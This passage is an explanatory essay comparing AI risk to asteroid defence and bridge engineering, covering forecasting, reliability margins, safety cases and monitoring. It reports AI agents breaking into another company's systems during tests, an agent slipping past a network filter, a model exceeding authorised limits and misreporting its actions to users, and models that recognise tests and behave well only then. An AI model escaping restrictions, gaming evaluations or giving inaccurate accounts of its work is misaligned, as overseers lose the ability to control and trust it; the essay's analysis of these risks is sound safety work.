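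A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below ε = 1%. The second overstates the chance of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000, but her record would barely show it. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred. On the logarithmic score, a common way to mark forecasts, the better forecaster's average advantage per question is around ε², or 0.0001. Luck moves individual scores by much more than that, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Detecting the difference would therefore take around 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. On the Brier score, another common measure, it would take a trillion.

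These enormous numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions and that most of the questions aren't about rare events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. That would be a feasible test of skill at forecasting rare events in general, but someone who forecasts floods and bank failures well might still be bad at forecasting what a superintelligence would do.

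Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the AI estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rules also encourage higher estimates, because a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring.

They are right about the numbers. A politician who hears of a 10% chance of extinction will naturally assume that somebody calculated it, and nobody did. But poor evidence for a danger isn't evidence of safety, as Scott Alexander's starship example showed. A government that leaves AI development alone is also relying on an estimate, that the risk is small enough to accept, and has no better basis for it.

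Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast the risk. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay, so they don't contradict themselves, but the unreliability of other people's forecasts doesn't support the claim.

Their better answer is that a state owes people a justification they could reasonably accept for restricting what they may do, and that a guess isn't one. This rule is sound when a mistake can be corrected. It is harder to apply to extinction, where, as they admit in their opening paragraph, concrete evidence may come too late. They still favour government policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. The reader replied that such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

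### What a 1% chance sets in motion

Space agencies agreed on how to respond to a small chance of an asteroid impact years before 2024 YR4 was discovered. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, according to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group's (SMPAG) *Meeting #23 (Oct 2024)* (2024). SMPAG, in which space agencies work out how they could deflect an asteroid, becomes active when the chance is above 1% and the object is larger than 50 metres.

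The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% at the end of January 2025, and IAWN sent out its first formal notification for this reason (IAWN, 2025). The United Nations then notified every member state, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth asteroids*. IAWN coordinated the use of large telescopes so that observers could check each other's work without duplicating it. It ended the alert with its *Final Notification* (2025), less than four weeks after the first notification.

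The median researcher's 5% estimate of AI risk and the median AI expert's 3% are above the 1% threshold, while the median superforecaster's 0.38% is below it. But the agencies chose 1% for objects that might destroy a city, and it would be strange to require the same probability for a danger to everyone. If a medium-sized asteroid would kill a million people, a 1% chance of impact means 10,000 expected deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, a chance of one in 800,000 gives the same expected number, and every median in the tournament and the surveys is far above that.

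Narayanan and Kapoor would call this a form of Pascal's wager, in which the stakes are so large that any made-up probability could justify anything. They would have a point if the threshold triggered something drastic. However, when 2024 YR4 had a 3% chance of hitting Earth, observers pointed more telescopes at it and planners studied their options, but nobody launched a spacecraft at it. If people treated AI the same way, a small and doubtful probability would justify paying for research, testing and plans, but it wouldn't by itself justify the pause in training that Tegmark wanted.

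Astronomers knew that more measurements of the asteroid's position would soon show whether it would hit Earth, because it was already on one orbit and they only had to find out which. No measurement of AI would settle its risk in this way, so AI researchers can't expect such a quick answer from further study.

Even with asteroids, people may have to act before they know whether one will hit. In early 2025 astronomers expected to lose sight of 2024 YR4 after April and not see it again until about June 2028. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found that the good times to launch a spacecraft to deflect it were late 2027 and most of 2028. If the chance of impact had stayed at 3%, space agencies would have had to start building the spacecraft before seeing the asteroid again, with a 97% chance that it would not be needed.

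They do at least know that the method works. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA's minimum for success was 73 seconds.

The result also made later plans more precise. A spacecraft of mass *m* that hits an asteroid of mass *M* from behind at speed *V* changes the asteroid's speed by β*Vm*/*M*. The factor β is larger than 1 because the crash throws out debris, which gives the asteroid an extra push. *Preliminary Analysis* uses a β of 3, within the range scientists estimated from DART, and a mass of 290 million kilograms for 2024 YR4. If a 100-kilogram spacecraft hit it at 10 km per second, its speed would change by about one centimetre per second. Over four years,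 that would move it more than 1,000 km.

Unlike people preparing for an asteroid, people preparing for superintelligence can't practise on a harmless one, and they have no formula for how much alignment research would be enough.

### Would there be a worldwide emergency project?

Russell expected an asteroid to set off a worldwide emergency project. The response to 2024 YR4 was worldwide and quick, but it was mostly astronomers doing their usual work with better telescopes. This case isn't a fair test of his prediction, since the object was small and the chance of impact never got far above 3%.

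American officials rehearsed a more serious case in April 2024, at a two-day exercise with foreign space agencies and the United Nations. In NASA's scenario, astronomers find an asteroid that may be several hundred yards across and has a 72% chance of hitting Earth in 14 years, possibly in a heavily populated part of North America, southern Europe or North Africa. After a few months, it moves too close to the Sun, and nobody can observe it for another seven months.

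NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024) says that having 14 years made decisions harder while so much was still uncertain. The participants clearly supported international cooperation at every stage, but they didn't understand how anyone would decide what to do or how much risk was acceptable. NASA also had limited ability to prepare the necessary missions quickly. *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) quotes the finding that neither the United States nor the international community had adequately defined the process for making such decisions. Lindley Johnson, NASA's former head of planetary defence, thought the largest gap was that astronomers haven't found all the asteroids.

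This is awkward for Russell and Tegmark, because they rely on the asteroid as the case where people would obviously act. The officials in the exercise had trouble deciding, even though the danger was much clearer than AI's and they had years to deal with it. But Russell's asteroid, like his aliens, can serve as a consistency argument, which doesn't depend on what governments would actually do.

Encouragingly, governments have prepared for a dangerous asteroid simply because they thought one might turn up one day. Nobody knew of an asteroid on course for Earth when NASA launched DART or when space agencies agreed on their thresholds. From August 2024, SMPAG met every week for an exercise in deflecting a hypothetical asteroid, and its members divided up the work on missions, spacecraft, costs, communication and law. If this preparation was sensible, the fact that nobody has built a superintelligence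 yet is not enough reason to dismiss preparing for one.

### Who would have to stop

An asteroid has no goals and no investors, and deflecting one deprives nobody of a benefit they expected. States could still disagree about who should pay, or about a push that was too weak and moved the point of impact from one country to another, but no government would want the asteroid to hit.

An AI company that stopped development would lose revenue and might let a competitor take the lead, which is why Tegmark wrote in 2023 that "no player can pause alone". He still compared the problem to an asteroid, an analogy that conveys how large the danger might be but leaves out these incentives, the main reason people don't act on it.

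People's influence also changes what the probability means. 2024 YR4 was always going to miss, and the 3.1% measured only astronomers' uncertainty about its path. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, so better data alone couldn't settle the question. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming that people do nothing, but if people did nothing about AI, there would be no AI and no risk. Every estimate of AI risk therefore includes a guess about how careful developers and governments will be. A forecaster who says 1% may be expecting them to take strong precautions, so it would be a mistake to cite her number as a reason not to take any.

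On the other hand, people have far more control over AI than over an asteroid, because they can stop a training run.

AI developers did halt some work in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the level of cyberattack ability that its safety rules class as "critical". Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Later that month, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had suspended external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI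 paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

The claim that nobody can stop AI development is too strong, because these pauses show that companies will hold back a product when something frightens them enough. But most of the pauses came after an incident and lasted a few weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to resume. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. By contrast, astronomers warned about the asteroid 2024 YR4 because it had crossed a threshold that many countries had agreed on, and no astronomer would have lost money if the alert had continued.

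In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the industry slow down together. He asked for outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination among companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. The other two steps need competitors or governments to agree. Within days, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

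On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Outside evaluators and auditors could make the evidence about AI a little more like the evidence about asteroids, because people who don't profit from a model would examine it and others could compare their findings. They can't calculate the probability of a disaster as astronomers can from an asteroid's orbit. But they could report, for example, that a model is able to break into other companies' computers, and a government could decide in advance what must happen after such a report, as space agencies did for asteroids with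 a 1% chance of impact. The accord and the companies' own pledges leave that decision to the company that built the model.

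## What does the bridge analogy ask of AI developers?

The bridge analogy is about how AI developers understand their job. It comes from Stuart Russell, who said that civil engineers talk about "building bridges", not "building bridges that don't fall down". He made a similar point about nuclear fusion, where researchers work on containment as a matter of course because a reaction nobody can contain is useless. He hoped AI researchers would come to treat safety the same way, so that "AI" would simply mean AI that is good for people.

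In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that the problem of controlling AI "requires a change in the definition of AI itself." He wants a machine that efficiently pursues a badly chosen objective to count as a failure, however clever it is, whereas the standard model of fixed objectives counts it as a success. He had already called the standard model "simply bad engineering" in his 2019 article.

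Civil engineers define their work this way. *Learning from other fields*, a slide from the computing association USENIX, quotes a definition of structural engineering as making structures that can "safely resist the forces to which they may be subjected". Engineers did not always meet that standard, and a quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed.

The analogy is compatible with some people specialising in safety. Russell mentions nuclear safety engineers, and asks whether they are "against electricity", to mock the idea that anyone who talks about AI risk is against AI. But a company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still fall short of his standard if the people who make its systems more capable leave safety to them.

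The analogy also doesn't require all work on AI risk to be engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and finds that this view leaves out some projects that aim to prevent harm from AI. Russell's analogy is compatible with those projects because it only describes what a developer's own job includes.

Other AI researchers have made similar comparisons. *Why They're Worried* (2023) is based on interviews with people who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. One of them was Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. He said that a civil engineer with a new way of building bridges wouldn't "just build a bridge and let the public try it." The roboticist Alan Winfield asked his interviewer to imagine a railway company with the motto "Move fast and break things".

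### A standard that needs no disaster

A listener can accept the conclusion of the bridge analogy without believing that something terrible may be on its way, a belief that the alien and asteroid analogies require. Someone who expects superintelligence in 300 years, or never, can still agree that a company shouldn't release a system without good reason to think it will behave as intended. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars therefore doesn't rebut the bridge analogy.

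The bridge analogy also puts the burden of proof on developers. Astronomers who warn of an asteroid have to show that it is a danger before anyone else has to act, whereas a bridge stays closed until its builders have shown that it will stand. If AI companies accepted this standard, they could no longer defend a release by pointing out that nobody has shown the system to be dangerous.

That is a lot to ask, and how much of it is reasonable depends on how much harm a system could do. Laying a plank across a ditch, for example, doesn't require an engineer's approval. So even under the bridge analogy, we need evidence about the dangers of AI to decide how demanding the standard should be.

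Russell thinks developers have a selfish reason to accept a demanding safety standard, because an industry that neglects safety may also lose the benefits it promised. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries gave up nuclear power or announced plans to. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it did just before Chernobyl.

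The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will take care of the serious risks from AI. Russell replies that such a culture, when it works, consists of people who point out how things could fail and then find ways to prevent those failures. Pinker contradicts himself if he relies on those people and also asks them to be quiet.

### How engineers know that a bridge will stand

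A bridge engineer has to estimate the load on each part of the bridge and how much load that part can bear. Both estimates are ranges, because traffic and the strength of steel vary. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which uses bridge building as a model for the design of safe AI, notes that steel manufacturers can usually provide very good figures for the spread in strength. Engineers can learn about other conditions from past observations, but the chance of an extreme value in the future remains uncertain.

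The engineer then needs a margin between strength and load that is large compared with the uncertainty in both. The *reliability index*, written β, measures this:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(strength variance + load variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. Suppose a girder's strength and the heaviest load in its lifetime vary independently and both follow a bell curve. The strength averages 182 units with a standard deviation of 18, and the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The average margin is 82 and its standard deviation is √(18² + 15²), or about 23.4, so β is 82 / 23.4, or about 3.5. The probability that the load exceeds the strength is then about 2 in 10,000.

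The main strength rules in the US bridge design code, from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, are also based on a target index of 3.5. The code requires designers to multiply the expected loads by factors above one and the calculated strength by a factor that is usually below one. These factors were chosen to bring β close to the target, so designers don't normally calculate β themselves.

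The formula also shows how much stronger the bridge must be when the engineer knows less about the traffic. If her uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the load from 15 to 45, β falls to 1.7 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 22, even though the average strength and average load are the same. To get β back to 3.5, she would have to raise the average strength from 182 to about 270. She could also study the traffic, which might be cheaper than the extra steel.

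Bridge engineers rely on more than calculation. The USENIX slide lists three techniques they have developed since the 1800s: learning from failures, adding redundancy so that a bridge survives the loss of a part, and making it three to six times as strong as the calculated load requires. A licensed engineer takes responsibility for the design, and inspectors check the bridge regularly after it opens. Engineers still need judgement when they follow the codes. In CIHT's *What I've learned from building bridges*, an engineer who keeps count of bridge collapses around the world complains that people tend to plug something into a computer and assume the answer will be all right.

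### Load and strength for an AI system

For an AI system, the load would be whatever pushes it towards causing harm, such as a user who wants help with a cyberattack, or a task that is easiest to finish by breaking a rule. The strength would be how well its training and the safeguards around it withstand that pressure. Nobody has a unit for either, so nobody can put them into the formula. The USENIX slide ends with the question of what computing's version of the safety margin would be.

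*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* says that some risks are hard to calculate even for bridges, such as oscillation, in which a bridge's movement reinforces itself. Feedback in complex AI systems will be even harder to handle, according to the paper, especially when a system learns by interacting with people. It says that designers who can't calculate how large a safety factor should be need a *safety culture* around them to help them decide.

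AI developers have rough counterparts to some of the bridge engineer's methods, such as load testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. If the models succeed, staff have found a weak point. If they fail, staff learn only that these models couldn't get out, whereas an engineer who has tested a girder knows how much weight it held.

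Bridge inspection also has a counterpart in AI development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that checks every small piece of text a model produces and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a suspected serious breach is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The checks add an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they cover, which developers accept for safety, as bridge builders accept the need for extra steel.

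Codes for AI are less developed than those for bridges. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages catastrophic risks under laws in California and the European Union, and lists ISO 42001, an international standard, as one of its influences. These rules require developers to assess and reduce risks, but they set no numerical target comparable to the 3.5 used for bridges. Individuals also don't need a professional licence to train a powerful model.

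### How small a risk is small enough?

Russell has proposed numbers for the most serious risk, human extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, an interview by the journalist Damian Whitworth, he assumes that a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable. He says the acceptable chance of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

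This implies that he puts the present risk at about one in a thousand per year, which is hardly extreme by the industry's own standards. Whitworth quotes estimates of between 10% and 25% from the heads of three AI companies for the chance of a catastrophe, without saying over what period. Spread over a century, 10% is also about one in a thousand per year.

Russell's limit is lenient in one respect, though it may look absurdly strict. If a meltdown would kill 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, yet Russell requires it to be only 10 to 100 times less likely. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-100-million annual risk of extinction still means 80 expected deaths a year.

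It would be very hard to show that an AI system meets the limit. On a bell curve, a failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to a β of about 6. In the girder example, an engineer could reach that on paper by raising the average strength from 182 to about 240, but the result wouldn't be believable. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she has overlooked some kind of load, and that load would bring the girder down one time in ten, the oversight alone adds a risk of one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the risk she calculated.

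Testing can't establish such a small risk either. As a rule of thumb, someone who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. By this rule, a developer would need 300 million years of operation without a failure, possibly spread across many copies, to show that a system fails less than once in 100 million years.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from AI. Their objection applies to Russell's limit too, but under the bridge standard it counts against the developer, who needs a reliable estimate. A company that can't tell whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million has not shown that it is below one in 100 million. So the limit can be useful even if nobody can calculate the risk, although a government that enforced it strictly would ban the most powerful systems until somebody could.

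Russell sometimes asks for even more. He told Whitworth that building AI more powerful than ourselves is like putting the whole world on an aeroplane that will never land, and that we can't board it unless we are "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job." Engineers don't offer absolute certainty, so his numerical limit is a more reasonable demand.

### Proof relative to a model

Since testing can't show that a risk is so small, Russell has long wanted mathematical proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he calls for AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, a phrase he admits is deliberately provocative. He uses air traffic control to explain how such a proof could apply to the physical world. Engineers can't predict exactly how each aeroplane will move, but they can describe the limits within which aeroplanes accelerate. If they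 prove that the control program prevents collisions for every movement within those limits, the proof holds as long as real aeroplanes stay within them. Bridge engineers similarly design for a heavy load without predicting which lorries will cross.

Russell also explains why proofs about AI are difficult. He thought it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN, a program that had taught itself to play Atari games, would never change its goal of maximising the score, because it could act only inside the game. But a robot in the real world might be able to tamper with the device that reports its score, and proving that it never will is harder. More generally, Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. So if an AI system could rewrite itself into any program, nobody could prove that all its possible successors are safe. Russell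 didn't know how far real systems would change in this way.

He would also build the machine differently, so that it is uncertain what people want and has to learn this from their behaviour. Such a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a household robot estimates that a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −50. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. If it waits and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the plan, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. A robot that was already certain what she wanted would gain nothing by waiting.

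The calculation assumes that the owner can recognise a bad plan. Russell acknowledges that people often act against their own preferences and a machine would have to allow for this. Still, the example shows what he means by making safety part of the definition of AI. The robot accepts the off switch because of how it pursues its main task, so nobody has to add this behaviour later.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with Max Tegmark and many others, generalises the idea of a proof into a proposal with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the air traffic example, the world model would contain the limits on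 how aeroplanes move, the specification would set the minimum distance between them, and the verifier would check the control program against both.

This is closer to bridge engineering than anything else in AI safety, because it would give developers a quantitative guarantee before a system is in use. It is realistic for narrow systems. Russell notes in *If We Succeed* that engineers routinely verify computer chip designs before production. A general assistant that writes programs and uses the internet is much harder, because someone would have to describe mathematically what counts as harm and how the world might respond to the assistant's actions. The guarantee is also only as reliable as its world model, just as the girder calculation was unreliable if the engineer had overlooked a load.

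OpenAI's account of its safeguards in November 2026 offers no guarantee of this kind for its most advanced models. The company relies on several layers of protection, hoping the others will hold if one fails. It says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training.

### Safety cases

Companies that can't prove a system safe can still be required to argue for its safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Including development, which covers training, matters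 because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

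- Training did not reward the models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests don't provoke them to do it.
- They haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, somebody could detect that reasoning.

The claims depend on one another. A model that hid its intentions well could behave perfectly in tests and at work, so good behaviour is much stronger evidence for the second and third claims if the fourth is true. If developers later train a model whose reasoning nobody can read, they know which part of the argument has failed, which they couldn't learn from a general assurance that the model is safe.

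OpenAI moved towards safety cases in autumn 2026. One reason it gave for keeping its largest training run on hold in August was to establish "more evidence of alignment". On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow. The guidelines covered training but not the later use of a model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full.

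By 18 November, OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI says the new requirements slow model releases.

The company had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman treated the decision as a normal part of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Russell was asking for this attitude. An unsafe bridge isn't finished, so an engineer who refuses to open it is doing ordinary work.

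But OpenAI still judges its own safety cases. An internal advisory group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions. In November the company gave Apollo and three other outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

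Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could give the industry its first common code, and perhaps decide what evidence a safety case must contain. The companies that build the systems would found it, whereas the association behind the US bridge code represents the state highway departments that pay for bridges and have to keep them open.

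## Where does the bridge analogy fail?

Stuart Russell himself distinguished AI from bridges when an interviewer on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 40* asked him whether computer science students should be seriously concerned about ethics. He said that people in any field that starts to affect the real world need to understand more than its technical side, but that AI raises a further problem. Bridges "don't think and participate and act in our democracy", as some AI systems may be starting to do. He added that he wasn't calling these systems minds, only saying that they function as if they were.

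Russell was talking about education, but the difference also matters for inspection. When engineers park loaded lorries on a new bridge and measure how far it sags, they can assume it will sag about as far under the same lorries next week, because a bridge has no goals and doesn't react to its inspectors.

### Passing a test

An AI system that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. Some systems can already tell, at least part of the time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it thought they were testing it.

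To see how much this weakens a test, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one fails it 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.6%. But suppose a dangerous model would recognise the test four times out of five and then behave well. It would fail only 19% of the time, so a pass would lower the chance of danger only to about 8%.

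Repeating a test may not help with an AI model. An engineer who doubts one measurement of a girder can take ten more, and random errors will tend to cancel out. But if a model recognises every test by the same clue, such as a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat, the developer learns almost nothing from ten more passes.

Even a product without a mind can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers in West Virginia had exposed the difference by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

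AI developers can also monitor a model in ordinary use, as OpenAI does. This catches bad behaviour that is fairly common and not too harmful. It offers little protection against a model that would misbehave only when it had a real chance of success, because the first attempt anyone saw might be the one that succeeded.

Critics object that nobody could ever disprove such a suspicion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is implausible without specific evidence. They are right that good behaviour shouldn't count as a sign of hidden malice. But we trust the colleague because we know a lot about why people bake for one another, and we have no comparable experience of systems more capable than ourselves. And if a model behaves worse whenever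 it thinks nobody is testing it, the developer has the specific evidence these critics ask for.

### Grown, not crafted

Bridge engineers choose every girder for a reason and know how strong its steel is, so they can calculate how the bridge will behave. Nobody chooses the billions of numbers in a neural network this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote a chapter to this difference in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Soares now leads. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a critical review in Understanding AI, quotes them as saying that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it." *Resources for Chapter 2*, a page on the book's website, adds that AIs are code running on computers but don't fit many of the assumptions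 people make about human inventions.

Developers choose the network's design, its training text and its training procedure, and they can read every number in the trained network. But they can't work out from those numbers how the system will behave in a new situation, the way an engineer can predict how a planned bridge will behave under a new kind of lorry. Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody can say whether large language models are safe, because nobody knows whether they reason or have learned goals of their own.

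He gave a simpler example in an Aventine podcast. A program that seems to recognise stop signs may be responding to something else in the pictures, such as the sky behind the signs. It would do well in every test with the usual sky, but could then fail catastrophically on the road.

One reply is that engineers don't have to understand how a material came about in order to use it. Builders made bridges from timber, which grows, long before anyone could explain its strength. They learned from experience which woods held up, and they used thick beams. Developers could similarly rely on extensive testing and wide safety margins. However, companies train bigger models because they expect them to gain new abilities, which timber doesn't do when it's used in a bigger bridge.

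Barnett and his colleagues think training gives developers more control than the word "grown" implies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced oddities such as the peacock's tail that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and his colleagues reply that evolution can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like a human upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. This is a good reason to expect that training usually works, as upbringing does, but bridge engineers aim for failure rates of a few in 10,000.

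Clara Collier's review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, argues that AI being grown may even be reassuring, because it learns from human writing. Collier also points out that Yudkowsky already expected AI to have uncontrollable values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft it by hand. That is a fair criticism of the book, since it suggests that "grown, not crafted" isn't what convinced him. But whatever his reasons were, the engineer still faces the problem that nobody can calculate what the network will do.

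Research into the internals of networks could reduce this difficulty. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model claimed to be the bridge. The next year the company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams up to three days to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model, not examine its internals or training data. These teams knew they were looking for a problem, and the model was no cleverer than they were, but the result shows that researchers can sometimes find a fault that conversation alone doesn't reveal.

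Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, hopes for more than partial checks. He told Fortune (2026) that his latest research points to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks, and that his optimism has risen "by a big margin" in a year. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to develop that solution. If it succeeds, AI companies would still have to adopt the solution.

### Two bridges that fell

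Bridge engineers have also built with a material they didn't understand well enough. In the early 1900s, the Quebec Bridge over the St Lawrence River was planned to have the world's longest span. Theodore Cooper, its consulting engineer, lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, but the designers kept using the weights they had estimated for the shorter bridge. Much of the steel was finished by the time Cooper learned that it weighed more than planned, and he judged the extra stress acceptable.

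In August 1907 workers noticed that some of the steel members near one of the piers were bending. Over a few weeks, the bend in one of them grew from three-quarters of an inch to about two inches. Engineers argued about whether the members had been bent all along, and work continued. An inspector travelled to New York to consult Cooper, who telegraphed the bridge company's office in Pennsylvania on 29 August to put no more load on the bridge. The instruction didn't reach Quebec before the bridge fell that afternoon, killing 75 workers.

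A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the company's chief designer. It also found that engineers knew too little about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. They could build a safe one, but they would have to use a lot of extra metal until they knew more, as the reliability index also implies. The replacement was much heavier. Its central span fell into the river during construction in 1916, killing 13 more workers, but the finished bridge is still in use.

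The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a different cause. Engineers had successfully built longer and slimmer suspension bridges for decades. On the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937, the truss that stiffens the deck is 25 feet deep, or 1/168 of the main span. At Tacoma, Leon Moisseiff, one of the most respected bridge designers of his time, used girders only eight feet deep for a span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1/350.

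The bridge opened in July 1940, and its deck moved up and down so much in the wind that people called the bridge Galloping Gertie. A university team tested scale models and had just suggested remedies when, on 7 November, the deck began to twist in a wind of about 40 miles per hour and tore apart. The only death was a dog left in a car. Moisseiff had allowed for the steady sideways push of much stronger winds, but not for the way a moving deck and the air around it can reinforce each other's motion. Engineers then stiffened the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge in New York, which had a similarly slender deck, and began to test designs for long bridges in wind tunnels.

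Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote about the history of design, thought this pattern was typical. Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human*, a set of notes on his best-known book, quotes his view that disasters can advance engineering more than all the successful structures in the world. He also thought long success makes failure almost inevitable, because it encourages designers to reduce safety margins. "Successes don't teach you anything," he told BuildingGreen. He wanted designers to worry about possible failures in advance and to learn from other people's mistakes.

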